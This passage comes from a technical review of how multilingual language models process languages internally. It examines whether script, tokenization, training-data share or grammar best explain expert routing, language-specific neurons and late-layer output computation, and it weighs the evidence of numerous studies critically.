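| Chinese (simplified) | 149,581 | 1,058 | 88,107 | 3,611 |
| Dutch | 102,703 | 4,234 | 75,084 | 7,540 |
| German | 103,270 | 4,880 | 80,593 | 8,470 |

With LLaMA's tokenizer, the Hebrew talks consist of 239 different tokens, each of which occurs about a thousand times on average, compared with 21 times for the average German token. Dutch has four times as many different tokens as Chinese, although Takase and Honda's sample of the web contained about twice as much Chinese as Dutch. This is probably because Dutch shares an alphabet with English and German and can reuse pieces of their words.

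Developers can also choose the tokenizer separately from the training data. The same Hebrew talks contain 17 times as many different tokens with umT5's tokenizer as with LLaMA's. OpenMoE's developers paired umT5's tokenizer with training text that was almost all English and code, so a language can have many tokens in the vocabulary even when it makes up little of the training text.

Some evidence suggests that a language's share of Common Crawl also has an effect that doesn't pass through tokenization. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examines a direction inside Qwen3-32B that corresponds to its assistant persona. Across 30 languages, this share still predicted the direction's strength and its similarity to the English direction after the researchers controlled for tokens per character. However, Qwen3-32B has no router, and tokens per character is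 not the same measure as the number of distinct tokens.

### Do routers simply follow the token?

If a router sends each token to the same experts in every context, a language with few different tokens might use few experts, however much of it the model had seen. Tokenization could then explain a pattern that might otherwise be attributed to frequency. OpenMoE reports evidence that routers do assign tokens to experts largely regardless of context.

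"OpenMoE: An Early Effort on Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models" examines where a model with 32 experts per expert layer sends particular tokens. The token "ed" went to a few fixed experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led", and so did "an", whether it was a word or the start of "another". The paper concludes that the model routes by token rather than by meaning. These routing patterns were already in place at the earliest saved checkpoints, and they persisted after the share of code in the training data fell from 52% to 20% and the training objective changed. DeepSeek-MoE, another open model, behaved similarly. Mixtral didn't, possibly because its developers built it from an already trained dense model.

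Fixed routing alone wouldn't force a language with few tokens to collapse, though. In Qwen3, every token goes to eight experts, so 16 tokens with no experts in common could cover all 128. More generally, if each token always goes to the same $K$ experts,

$$H_{\text{usage}} \le H_{\text{token}} + \log_2 K$$

where $H_{\text{token}}$ is the entropy of the token frequencies in the text. With $K = 8$, a token entropy of 4 bits is enough to allow the full 7 bits of usage entropy. Sixteen equally common tokens have that entropy, and Hebrew has 27 letter shapes, counting the special forms of five letters at the end of a word. Even Hebrew spelled letter by letter could in principle spread over nearly every expert.

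The rival account therefore needs a second assumption, that the tokens of such a language resemble one another and so go to the *same* experts. This is plausible, since in OpenMoE one expert took "can", "will" and "would", and another "have", "has" and "had". *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the mathematical reason. A router multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, so similar vectors must get similar scores. If a model has not learned clearly distinct vectors for Hebrew letters, it will route them alike.

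But later work casts doubt on the first assumption. When Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and a sentence about code, gpt-oss-20b used mostly the same experts in the first layer but increasingly different ones in later layers. They suspect that OpenMoE's fixed routing came from too little training. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a similar test on a model with a different kind of router. In that test, 86% of the experts for "bank" differed between a muddy river bank and a central bank.

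In these results, the effect of the input token is strongest in the early layers, but the Hebrew and Japanese collapse happens in the last ones. An explanation based on the *output* token fits better, because by the last layers the vectors mostly determine which token comes next. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), experts in the late layers of OLMoE each promote narrow sets of vocabulary. If a model writes Hebrew one letter at a time, it has only a few dozen possible next tokens, and a few late experts might be enough to promote them all.

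Comparisons between languages count against even this version, because having many tokens evidently doesn't guarantee wide routing. Swahili and Dutch both use the Latin alphabet, so they should have thousands of different tokens under most tokenizers. Yet Swahili had low usage entropy in Qwen3, and Dutch had lower usage entropy than English in OLMoE.

The effect of further training is stronger evidence. Bar Joseph and colleagues mention no change to either model's tokenizer, so their Hebrew text presumably consisted of the same tokens before and after continual pre-training, yet its routing widened. The tokenizer may have made the collapse more likely, but it didn't make it inevitable. OpenMoE's finding that routing settles early and then stays the same clearly doesn't hold for these models.

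Wang and colleagues offer a better explanation of that widening. They write each token's vector as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the part that all tokens in the training text share and $\xi_i$ is the part that distinguishes each token. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a load-balancing loss pushes the router to give $\mu$ the same score for every expert, so $\mu$ doesn't affect which experts are chosen.

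The proof concerns what *all* tokens have in common, but a similar effect might occur within a single language. All Hebrew tokens share whatever makes a vector recognisably Hebrew, and this could pull them towards the same experts. The loss puts almost no pressure on a rare language, so it would weaken that pull only once Hebrew made up much of the training text. Until then, Hebrew tokens would be routed to fewer experts even with an excellent tokenizer.

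Wang and colleagues also found that, in deep layers, prompts on unrelated subjects sometimes used nearly identical experts while the model was processing them, but their routing diverged once it began to generate, so routing on the prompt didn't predict routing on the answer. Bar Joseph and colleagues measured routing only on existing text, so the collapse might be milder, or different, when a model generates Hebrew.

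### Romanization and shuffled words

One way to separate script from grammar is to change the script while keeping the language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by romanizing text, which means converting it into Latin letters. They used dense Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, so their results concern neurons rather than experts.

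The researchers looked for neurons that were active mainly in one language, and for similar features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks an internal vector into a small number of more interpretable parts. They then compared the sets from native and romanized text by dividing the number of units in both sets by the number in at least one.

For languages written in non-Latin scripts, such as Hindi, this overlap was typically below 0.3, even though the words and grammar were the same. The models didn't treat romanized text like English either, since its overlap with English units was close to zero. The larger models could translate romanized text reasonably well, so they evidently understood much of it.

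Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect. The overlap between the original and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, including Japanese, Chinese, Thai and Korean. Japanese, Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so their scores depend on how the researchers found the word boundaries. Korean and the Cyrillic-script languages do use spaces, and they were stable too.

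The shuffling result suggests that word order has little to do with which neurons respond to a language. It doesn't rule out other parts of grammar, because shuffling leaves every word form intact. A neuron that responds to Hebrew word patterns or Hindi endings would still respond.

So far, these tests concern only how a model reads. To see which neurons matter for output, Verma and colleagues changed their activity and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. They either replaced a neuron's activity with its average for the other language or set it to zero. The table gives perplexity relative to the unmodified Llama 3.2 1B, so 1 means no change:

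| Neurons | Intervention | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected only with native script | Other language's average | 1.50 | 0.31 |
| Selected with native and romanized text | Other language's average | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Selected only with normal word order | Set to zero | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Selected with normal and shuffled order | Set to zero | 1.12 | 2.79 |

The model had switched to writing English, so the figure of 0.31 does not show a large improvement in Hindi. In the larger Llama 3 8B, changing the corresponding Hindi neurons multiplied perplexity by 7.74. So script-specific neurons affect output, including the choice of language.

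Verma and colleagues conclude that the neurons most important for generation are those that survive changes in surface form. The shuffling rows support this, but the romanization rows don't, because the neurons that survived romanization hardly mattered, while the script-specific ones mattered a great deal. The English row is hard to interpret because English is already in Latin letters. Its "native-only" neurons presumably stopped standing out as English once the other languages appeared in Latin letters too.

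The study's main limitation is that it didn't separate script from frequency. Hindi in Latin letters with diacritics is much rarer in training text than Hindi in its own script, so romanization changed the script, the tokens and their frequency at once. Verma and colleagues argue that a lack of data can't be the explanation, because the larger models can translate romanized text. But a model can translate a rare form of a language and still process it differently because it is rare.

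### One language in two alphabets

Serbian avoids much of this problem because its speakers regularly write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Software can convert text between the two without loss, so the grammar, words and meaning stay the same. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared 300 sentences in both alphabets, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a dense model with 62 layers.

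For each sentence, Karne recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active at the last token. Averaged over the layers, the overlap between Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic was 0.73. The overlap between Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic, was only 0.50. Even rewording an English sentence changed more features than switching the Serbian alphabet did, with an overlap of 0.63.

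The figure of 0.73 seems to contradict Verma and colleagues' result, and Karne suggests that romanized text is too unnatural to isolate the effect of script. The two studies also measured different things. Verma and colleagues compared only units they had selected for responding to one language, while Karne compared all active features, most of which probably aren't specific to any language. Both results could be right if changing the script affects language-specific processing much more than the rest.

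The effect of script also depended on depth. The overlap between the alphabets stayed high through most of the network and dropped sharply near the output, although Karne treats this as only suggestive. A second test showed a clearer trend. Karne took features that responded to a sentence's content in both English and Russian, and counted how often they failed to respond to the same sentence in Serbian:

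| Layer | Missed in Latin | Missed in Cyrillic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

Grammar can't explain this gap, because both versions have the same grammar. Karne favours frequency as the explanation, since an estimated 70% of Serbian text is in Latin letters and 30% in Cyrillic. But that difference in frequency is small next to the roughly 180-fold difference between English and Japanese in Qwen3. The Serbian test isolates script much better than romanization does, though not completely.

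Tokenization also differs slightly, at 1.98 tokens per word in Latin letters and 2.26 in Cyrillic. Karne found that the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in feature overlap between sentences. This makes sentence length an unlikely cause, but it doesn't test whether the tokens themselves matter. Karne also didn't run the same check on the failure rates in the table.

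The model processed finished sentences in this experiment but did not generate any Serbian. The growing gap in deep layers therefore shows that script can matter there, but not that it changes how a model produces words.

### More neurons for non-Latin scripts

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons specific to each of 21 languages in four dense models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 1,492 for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese. Latin-script languages had fewer. Swedish and Danish shared 290, which the researchers report as about three-quarters of each language's total, so each had fewer than 400. Most of the language-specific neurons were in layers 17 to 28 of 32, where the logit lens also began to show words of the target language.

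The researchers suggest that complex scripts need dedicated neurons, but they didn't separate the effect of script from that of data share. Of the three non-Latin languages, Tibetan has by far the least text and the most neurons, while Chinese has the most text and the fewest neurons. Rarity alone could produce that order. The choice of languages may also contribute, because the sample included six Germanic languages. Language choice may also have affected Chen and colleagues' counts of exclusive experts.

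Languages with non-Latin scripts have more specialised neurons, but this is compatible with Hebrew and Japanese using fewer experts because the two counts measure different things. A neuron is language-specific if other languages rarely activate it, whereas usage entropy measures how widely a language's tokens spread across experts. Hebrew could have many language-specific neurons, all inside a few experts. The neuron counts are therefore evidence about separation between languages, and can't confirm or refute that Hebrew and Japanese use fewer experts.

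Gurgurov and colleagues identified the neurons while the models were reading, but they also tested output. They asked Llama 3.1 simple questions in one language, switched off that language's neurons and boosted those of another. With the largest set of neurons, the model answered in the intended language 55% of the time. This worked best for well-resourced languages. Chinese, Japanese, Korean and German were among the easiest to switch to. A non-Latin script evidently didn't prevent control of the output language when the model had seen enough text in that language.

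## What happens when the training mixture changes?

Languages with plenty of training text tend to be the easiest to control in a model's output, but they also differ from rarer languages in script, vocabulary and grammar. One way to separate the effects of frequency and structure is to keep the languages the same and change how much of each one a model sees. Researchers have trained only small models from scratch this way. Comparisons of existing larger models provide some further evidence, although those models usually differ in more than their training text.

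### Late separation under every mixture

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained five models, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. Four were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other languages split the rest evenly. The fifth was trained on equal amounts of the four languages other than English. The researchers trained the tokenizer on a sample with equal amounts of all five languages, so it didn't favour English more in one mixture than in another.

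To see what the models had learned, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that reproduces the outputs of a model's feed-forward networks using a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer and any later one. For each feature $f$, the researchers measured how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

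$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the fraction of the feature's activating text sequences that are in language $l$. The score is 0 for a feature that responds to only one language and 1 for a feature that responds equally to all five languages. A feature that responds equally to French and German, and to no other language, scores 0.43.

In all four mixtures with English, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English had the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B also followed this pattern. A set of four-layer models trained on translated children's stories did not, and their scores were similar in every layer. Harrasse and colleagues attribute this to the models having so few layers, although the simpler text may also have contributed.

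The late features affect which language the model writes in. When the researchers switched off one language's late features and added another's, the right word in the second language rose sharply in the model's ranking of next tokens. Making it the top prediction usually took further changes.

A larger model also separated languages only in its later layers. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages. English made up half the text, and the other eight, including Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian, made up 6.25% each. The researchers gave the model words to translate and used the logit lens to score the same word in all nine languages at every layer. The scores stayed close together until about layer 15 and then diverged.

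A language doesn't have to be rare to have its own late computation, since English, Arabic and Chinese all had it in the balanced model, where their shares of the training text were equal. Distance from a dominant language can't explain it either, because the model without English had no dominant language. A more likely reason is that any multilingual model has to produce a word in one particular language, whatever text it was trained on.

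### What a larger share of English changes

The mixture did affect how many features the languages shared. As English rose from 20% to 90% of the text, each of the other languages fell from 20% to 2.5%, or from about 710 million tokens to 89 million. Meanwhile, the proportion of their features that also counted as English features rose from about 77% to 84%. In the balanced model, the other languages shared more features with one another (89% on average) than with English, but this difference had nearly disappeared at 90% English.

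Only the direction of this trend is reliable. Harrasse and colleagues define a feature as specific to a language if it is active on at least 3% of tokens and if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could meet this definition for two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each, so the overlaps should be close to zero. The published percentages therefore probably come from a looser definition.

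The researchers also found a few features in each language that were active on 50% to 100% of its tokens. Such features can't represent the meaning of particular words, so they presumably mark the language itself. Dominant languages had fewer of them. The researchers suggest that English is the default, so a model needs dedicated features mainly to write in other languages. This would also explain why Chen and colleagues could disable the late experts exclusive to English in Qwen3 without losing any English answers.

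Scarcity also affected more than the output stage. The 90% English model failed to give the opposite of "men" in Arabic, and it lacked a group of features linking men and women that was active for most other languages. The group appeared for Arabic when English made up only 50% of the training mixture. Adding the group artificially to the 90% English model made it answer correctly in Arabic. In this one example, a shortage of Arabic text had weakened both the model's access to a shared concept and its ability to write the word.

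Even the balanced model, trained on equal shares of each language, performed best in English, and its features for the task were more strongly active on English prompts. Tokenization may be part of the reason. With the balanced tokenizer, Arabic still took 1.97 tokens per word and English 1.53, and 89% of the Arabic tokens were fragments with no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English ones. The researchers found no sign that Arabic had too small a share of the tokenizer's vocabulary, so they attribute the splitting to how Arabic builds words. But the English text apparently came from a different collection than the rest, and its quality may have differed too.

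Fine-tuning models on Arabic, German or Chinese changed features most in the late layers. In the last layer, the features that changed most consistently favoured the language used for fine-tuning. More text in a language therefore seems to mainly affect how the model produces output in that language. Fine-tuning a model on more English would be a useful control, since any training might change the last layers most.

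### Routing after equal exposure

These models have no routers, so they can't be used to test whether balanced data spreads a language more widely across experts. The closest test is Khandelwal and colleagues' further training of OLMoE, which narrowed but didn't close the gap in usage entropy between English and other languages. They used 35 billion tokens of new text, split equally among English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian, or about 5 billion per language.

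The load-balancing penalty doesn't explain the remaining gap, because the minimum entropy it imposes depends on a language's share, and all seven shares were equal. English probably kept an advantage from the original training, which used about 140 times as much text as the additional training. Hebrew overtook English in Nemotron, but it made up more of the new text. A language's share of recent text clearly affects its routing, but apparently doesn't erase the effect of earlier training.

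During the additional training, the model's English score on Belebele, a reading test where guessing gives 25%, fell from 59.0% to 39.0%. Its Russian score rose slightly to 36.8% and its Spanish score to 36.4%. Although the model was then only a little better at English than at Russian or Spanish on this test, English text still spread over more experts, so English ability alone doesn't explain the lasting difference.

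Khandelwal and colleagues had expected the balanced mixture, which contained more non-English text, to make routing more sensitive to language. In most of this model's layers, it instead led languages to use a wider range of experts without separating the languages much further. Routing became more language-specific mainly in the final layers, which had routed all the non-English languages alike but now distinguished between them.

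The researchers then tested what predicts which languages use similar experts in the last layer. They compared 14 languages, including seven that weren't in the new training mixture, and measured vocabulary overlap on parallel chapters of the Bible. They also used a database of language features to compare grammar, sounds, ancestry and location:

| Measure | Rank correlation with difference in routing |
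|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.56 |
| Geography | 0.46 |
| Phonology (sounds) | 0.36 |
| Syntax (sentence structure) | 0.30 |
| Language family | 0.11 |

The first correlation is negative because languages that share more tokens have more similar routing. The others are positive, presumably because the database expresses them as distances. Vocabulary overlap is the best predictor, but it is only modestly better than geography. The 91 pairs come from just 14 languages, each appearing in 13 pairs, so they provide far less evidence than 91 independent data points would.

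Vocabulary overlap also depends partly on script. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens in this tokenizer, whereas Spanish and Catalan, which are also closely related, share only about 20%. Hindi and Marathi are both written in Devanagari, and a tokenizer mainly for English probably has few Devanagari tokens, so both languages have to use the same small set. The correlation may therefore partly reflect a shared script that the tokenizer covers poorly.

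Urdu would be a good test of whether script or grammar is the better guide to which experts to train, because its grammar is very close to Hindi's but it uses a form of the Arabic script. Khandelwal and colleagues trained on Urdu text, updating only the late experts most strongly associated with Arabic, and accuracy on a grammar test rose from 83.3% to 86.5%. They don't report the same experiment with Hindi's experts, so this result doesn't show whether matching by grammar would have worked better.

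### The frequency of individual words

Changing a language's share of the training data also changes how often a model sees each word in that language. Comparing words within a language can separate the two effects. Körner and colleagues did something close to this by testing 100 concepts whose English words ranged from common to fairly rare. They saved the model 200 times during training, once every 185 million tokens, and recorded when it first translated each word correctly in each of the 72 translation directions.

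At first, the model mostly copied. After about 9.5 billion tokens, it could repeat words with 94% accuracy and scored above 90% on grammar tests in six languages, but when asked to translate a word, it often returned the same word or one of the examples in the prompt. It began to translate pairs with no tokens in common after about 11 billion tokens. By the end of training, at 37 billion tokens, it translated 32.1% of all pairs correctly.

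The researchers counted how often the model had seen the original word and its translation, and how often the two had appeared within 150 characters of each other. Together, these counts explained only 8.7% of the variation in when a pair was first translated correctly. The original word's frequency accounted for 45.1% of that 8.7%, and the frequency of the translation, which the model had to write, for only 17.6%. Taken at face value, this means a word's frequency hardly affects when a model learns to produce it.

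But the test could miss even a very strong effect of frequency, because Körner and colleagues counted occurrences only until the model first translated the pair. Suppose a model needs to see every word exactly 1,000 times before it can translate it. A common word might reach that number after 12 billion tokens and a rare one after 30 billion, so frequency would completely determine the order of learning. Yet both words would have a count of 1,000 when the model first translated them, so the count would explain none of the difference in timing. Counts taken over the whole training run, or at a fixed early point, would avoid this problem.

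The analysis also left out the more than 40% of pairs that the model never translated. If rare words were more common in that group, leaving it out would make frequency look less important. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against an effect of word frequency, and even weaker evidence about the frequency of single tokens, since many of the words consist of several tokens.

The study does give better evidence about the *amount* of text in a language, because each language's share stayed the same while its total grew. The researchers combined layers from different points in training to see when each part of the model developed. Middle layers from halfway through training, placed between the first ten and last eight layers of the finished model, gave about 90% of the final accuracy. Last layers from the same period, combined with the rest of the finished model, did slightly worse.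 The output stage therefore seems to have kept improving slightly longer than the shared middle layers as the model saw more text.

Differences also remained among the eight languages other than English, which all had the same share of the training data. The model was better at translating into Japanese and Chinese than out of them, which the researchers tentatively link to the languages' distinctive scripts. The model also seems less likely to copy the original word when the target language uses a different script. The late layers raised the scores of wrong-language words more when those words used the same script as the right answer. The logit lens has its own biases between scripts, but unequal shares can't explain these differences.

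### The language of the middle layers

Finished models trained on different mixtures show a clearer change in the middle layers than at the output. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, applied the logit lens to models for Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. For each language, they compared Llama 2 with a model adapted by further training and another trained from scratch on a more even mixture. The Japanese comparison included an earlier Swallow model, based on Llama 2 rather than Qwen3. When the models filled in a missing Japanese word, their middle layers differed:

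| Model | Training text | Language of the word in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% English, 48.6% Japanese, from scratch | Mainly Japanese |

Japanese grammar is the same in all three cases, so it can't explain the difference. The prominence of English in Llama 2's middle layers must come from its training. The models also differ in tokenizer and training method, but their order fits the amount of Japanese well, apart from Swallow's late start. English remained prominent in Swallow even though 90% of its additional text was Japanese, much as English routing remained distinctive in OLMoE after balanced training.

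The output stage changed less. When LLM-jp-3 translated the French word for "preparation" into Chinese, the Japanese word appeared in the middle layers, and the Chinese word replaced it near the end. Llama 2 follows a similar path with English in place of Japanese. Zhong and colleagues found that Japanese was more prominent in LLM-jp-3's middle layers when the model was translating into Chinese than into French. The mixture determines which languages are available as intermediate steps, and their similarity to the input or output language affects which one the model uses.

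One example separates the choice of language from the choice of content. When asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama 2 answered with the Japanese word for "English". Its late layers produced a Japanese word, but the answer fits an English-speaking country. The two Japanese models answered with the word for "Japanese".

The French results were less clear. Lucie sometimes gave higher probabilities to English words in its middle layers, even though it was trained on nearly equal amounts of French and English. The researchers suspect that shared spellings are responsible. Their Arabic test words came from machine translation that they couldn't fully check, so the Japanese and Chinese results are more reliable.

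The training mixture also seems to affect how a model relates a language to its vocabulary. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained simple classifiers to identify the language of a sentence from the internal vectors of six models. They then found the vocabulary tokens closest to the direction that the classifier associated with Chinese. In models trained mostly on English, 3.90% of these tokens were Chinese, compared with 16.43% in models trained on substantial amounts of Chinese.

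Kim and Lee conclude that the training data leaves an imprint on the model's internal geometry, but they didn't correct for how many Chinese tokens each vocabulary contains. If 4% of one vocabulary and 16% of another were Chinese, tokens chosen at random would produce almost the same result. The two groups are also just two model families, Llama and Qwen, whose tokenizers differ, so the fourfold gap could come from the tokenizers alone. The gap also isn't specific to output computation, because the measurements come from whichever layer gave the Chinese direction the most tokens, and in some models that layer was near the start.

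### Separating data share from distance

Languages that differ more from English usually make up less of a model's training text, but a model trained mainly on Chinese is an exception. In *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared Llama 2 7B with Baichuan2 7B, a Chinese-English model of the same size and similar design. They estimate that about 55% of Baichuan2's training text is Chinese, although its developers haven't published the exact proportion.

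They used brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. For each model, they trained a regression to predict brain activity from the model's internal vectors for the same text, and tested it on parts of the recording it hadn't seen. They divided the resulting correlation by the highest value that the noise in the scans would allow, so a score of 1 would be as good as possible:

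| Model | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, mostly English | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B, mostly Chinese | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| BLOOM 7B, multilingual | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Each of the first two models did best in its main training language, so English has no inherent advantage on this measure. The abstract describes English as Baichuan2's worst language, but French scored lower. This favours share of training data over grammatical distance as the explanation. French is slightly closer to Chinese than English is (0.44 against 0.48 on the researchers' measure of grammatical difference), but Baichuan2's training data was mainly Chinese and English.

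Llama 2, however, scored 0.70 for French and 0.50 for Chinese, although Meta reported almost equal shares of training data for the two languages (0.16% and 0.13%). French may score higher because of its similarity to English, its alphabet or its tokenization. Llama 2's tokenizer splits a Chinese word into 3.8 tokens on average and a French word into 1.5. Data share seems to explain which language ranks first, but not the order of languages with very little training data.

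Guo and colleagues also report that grammatical distance predicts lower scores after they control for training share. But with three languages, there are at most three distances for each type of model, which leaves about one degree of freedom, so a line can fit well by chance. Each language's scans also came from a different institution. The researchers treat the effect of distance as a pattern to test in at least ten languages. They also report a negative correlation between training share and score after controlling for distance, which would mean that more text makes the match worse. This contradicts their conclusion and is probably a sign error.

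Their analysis of layers shows that the effects of tokenization can easily be mistaken for a difference between languages. In XLM-R, an older multilingual model with 24 layers, the best match with brain activity was at layer 15 for English and French, but at layer 18 for Chinese. Across their full analysis, the delay for Chinese was 1.8 layers. It shrank to 0.7 layers when they controlled for fertility, the average number of tokens per word, so fertility accounts for about 60% of the delay. That estimate has a wide range of uncertainty (42% to 76%), and 60% is an upper limit, because languages that need more tokens per word may also pack more information into each word.

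In Baichuan2, the order was reversed, with the best layer at 18.1 for Chinese and 19.8 for English. Guo and colleagues take this as support for the tokenization explanation, since Baichuan2's tokenizer handles Chinese much better than Llama 2's does. But it still uses slightly more tokens per word for Chinese (1.6) than for English (1.4). If tokens per word alone determined the order, the best layer for Chinese would come slightly later than for English, not 1.7 layers earlier. The model's greater exposure to Chinese in training is a better explanation for the reversal.

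The brain study helps separate data share from distance, but it is only indirect evidence about how a model writes. It concerns how a model represents text that it reads, and the best layers were in the middle of the network or a little beyond.

### What depends on the mixture

The frequency explanation covers some features of late computation much better than others:

| Feature | When the mixture changes | Main evidence |
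|---|---|---|
| Languages separate near the output | Present in every mixture, given enough layers | Harrasse and colleagues, Körner and colleagues |
| Overlap with English features | Rises with English's share | Harrasse and colleagues |
| Number of experts a language uses | Rises with more text in that language | Khandelwal and colleagues |
| Separate late routes for different non-English languages | Become clearer with balanced training | Khandelwal and colleagues |
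| Main language of the middle layers | Follows the mixture | Zhong and colleagues |

A shortage of data could explain why the output computation specific to Hebrew or Japanese is narrow, but it can't explain why that computation exists, since common languages have their own too. In OLMoE, the scarce languages shared a few late experts, and further training gave them more experts and more distinct routes. A collapse like the one in Hebrew may therefore mean that a model has too little language-specific output computation, because it has learned to process most rare languages the same way.

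The six non-English languages in OLMoE's new training mixture had equal shares, so differences in how the model routes them must come from something other than the amount of text, such as shared vocabulary, script or grammar. Once a model has seen enough text to tell these languages apart, the amount no longer predicts which ones it routes similarly.

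## Do linguistic properties matter once the amount of data is accounted for?

A model does some of its work at the output only because a language's grammar requires it. English verbs usually take an ending in the past tense and Chinese verbs don't, so writing *walked* involves a step that writing its Chinese equivalent doesn't, however much text the model has seen in either language. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for that step inside a model in *The Same But Different*, and their findings are the best evidence for the typology explanation.

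### A step that English needs and Chinese lacks

The prompts had the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which the model should complete with *walked*. In the Chinese version the verb keeps the same form, so the model only has to repeat it. The experiment tested 62 regular verbs on Qwen2-0.5B, a small Alibaba model with 24 layers. Alibaba's models focus on English and Chinese, so a shortage of Chinese text is unlikely to explain any difference between the two languages.

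The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work independently. Some heads in the late layers raised the scores of the verb in the first sentence and of related words. When the researchers disabled three of these copying heads, the correct verb fell in the model's ranking of next tokens by an average of 142 places in English and about 200 in Chinese.

Two other heads favoured past-tense verbs in general and Chinese verbs with the suffix *le*, which marks a completed action, so they seem to encode something about the past that applies to both languages. But they had a clear role only in English, where disabling them moved the present-tense verbs up by 83 places on average in the model's ranking. In Chinese, the correct verb moved by only about five.

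Disabling the feed-forward networks in the last four layers produced the sharpest difference between English and Chinese. In English, the number of verbs for which the model's top prediction was correct fell from 36 to 11 out of 62. In Chinese, it fell from 16 to 15. The English failures were often other forms of the right verb, such as *visit* or *visits* instead of *visited*.

In its last layers, the model turns a verb it has already selected into the form that English requires. This language-specific step depends on grammar, so training on more Chinese text wouldn't make the model do the same in Chinese, whose grammar doesn't require it.

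But the experiment doesn't show that these networks only mark verbs. The English prompts required the model to change a word, while the Chinese ones only required it to repeat one. Testing an English prompt that needs only repetition, such as "Yesterday I walked. Last week I also", would show whether the late networks matter for English in general. Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to one pair of languages and a few phenomena.

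Another task works the same way in English and Chinese. The correct completion of "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" is *Mary*. The multilingual model BLOOM-560M used mostly the same attention heads for this task in both languages. The correlation between how often each head was active in English and in Chinese was 0.72. Within English, the same correlation between this task and the past-tense task was 0.48.

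Two models, one trained on English and the other on Chinese, also solved the task in nearly the same way. Neither had learned from a mixture of the two languages, so the similarity must come from the task itself or from something that English and Chinese text have in common.

### How much capacity does an operation get?

Grammar can determine that a model needs a component without determining how large or reliable that component becomes. Training changes a model's weights to reduce its average prediction error over all the training text. The benefit of learning an operation is therefore roughly

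$$\text{benefit} \approx p \times u \times g$$

where $p$ is the language's share of the training tokens, $u$ is the fraction of its tokens that depend on the operation, and $g$ is the average improvement in prediction each time.

Suppose that 3% of English tokens depend on marking the past tense, that 15% of Hebrew tokens depend on choosing the right verb form, and that learning either operation helps equally on each of those tokens. Takase and Honda estimate that English makes up 73.4% of Qwen3's training data, and Hebrew is probably below 0.05%. The total benefit is then 0.734 × 0.03 = 0.022 for English and at most 0.0005 × 0.15 = 0.000075 for Hebrew, or nearly 300 times less. Training therefore puts far less pressure on the model to improve the Hebrew operation, even though Hebrew needs it five times as often as English needs past-tense marking.

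The 3% and 15% are invented, and capacity may not grow in proportion to the benefit. The calculation only shows how frequency can limit a component that exists because of grammar. It also assumes that the model learns each language's operations separately. If the model could reuse for Hebrew an operation it had learned from Arabic, Hebrew's share would matter less.

### Which languages share grammatical machinery?

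Models do reuse grammatical operations across languages. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, showed this by changing internal vectors and observing the effect on the next word. One of their tests used pairs such as "The man near the cabinet", which needs *is*, and "The men near the cabinet", which needs *are*. For each language, they trained a single direction $a$ in the model's internal space to control this choice. If $b$ is the vector from the singular sentence and $s$ the vector from the plural one, the intervention replaces $b$ with

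$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

This gives $b$ the plural sentence's value along $a$ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The researchers then applied the direction they had found in English to an Italian sentence. If the prediction changes from *è* ("is") to *sono* ("are"), the model must represent number similarly in both languages.

They repeated this for pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she") and for questions embedded in a sentence ("I know what she saw"). The tests covered 15 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, although some languages lack some of the constructions (Chinese, for example, doesn't mark verbs for number). In all four models, directions from one language worked far better in other languages than in control tests, such as one that replaced *is* and *are* with the meaningless answers *dog* and *run*.

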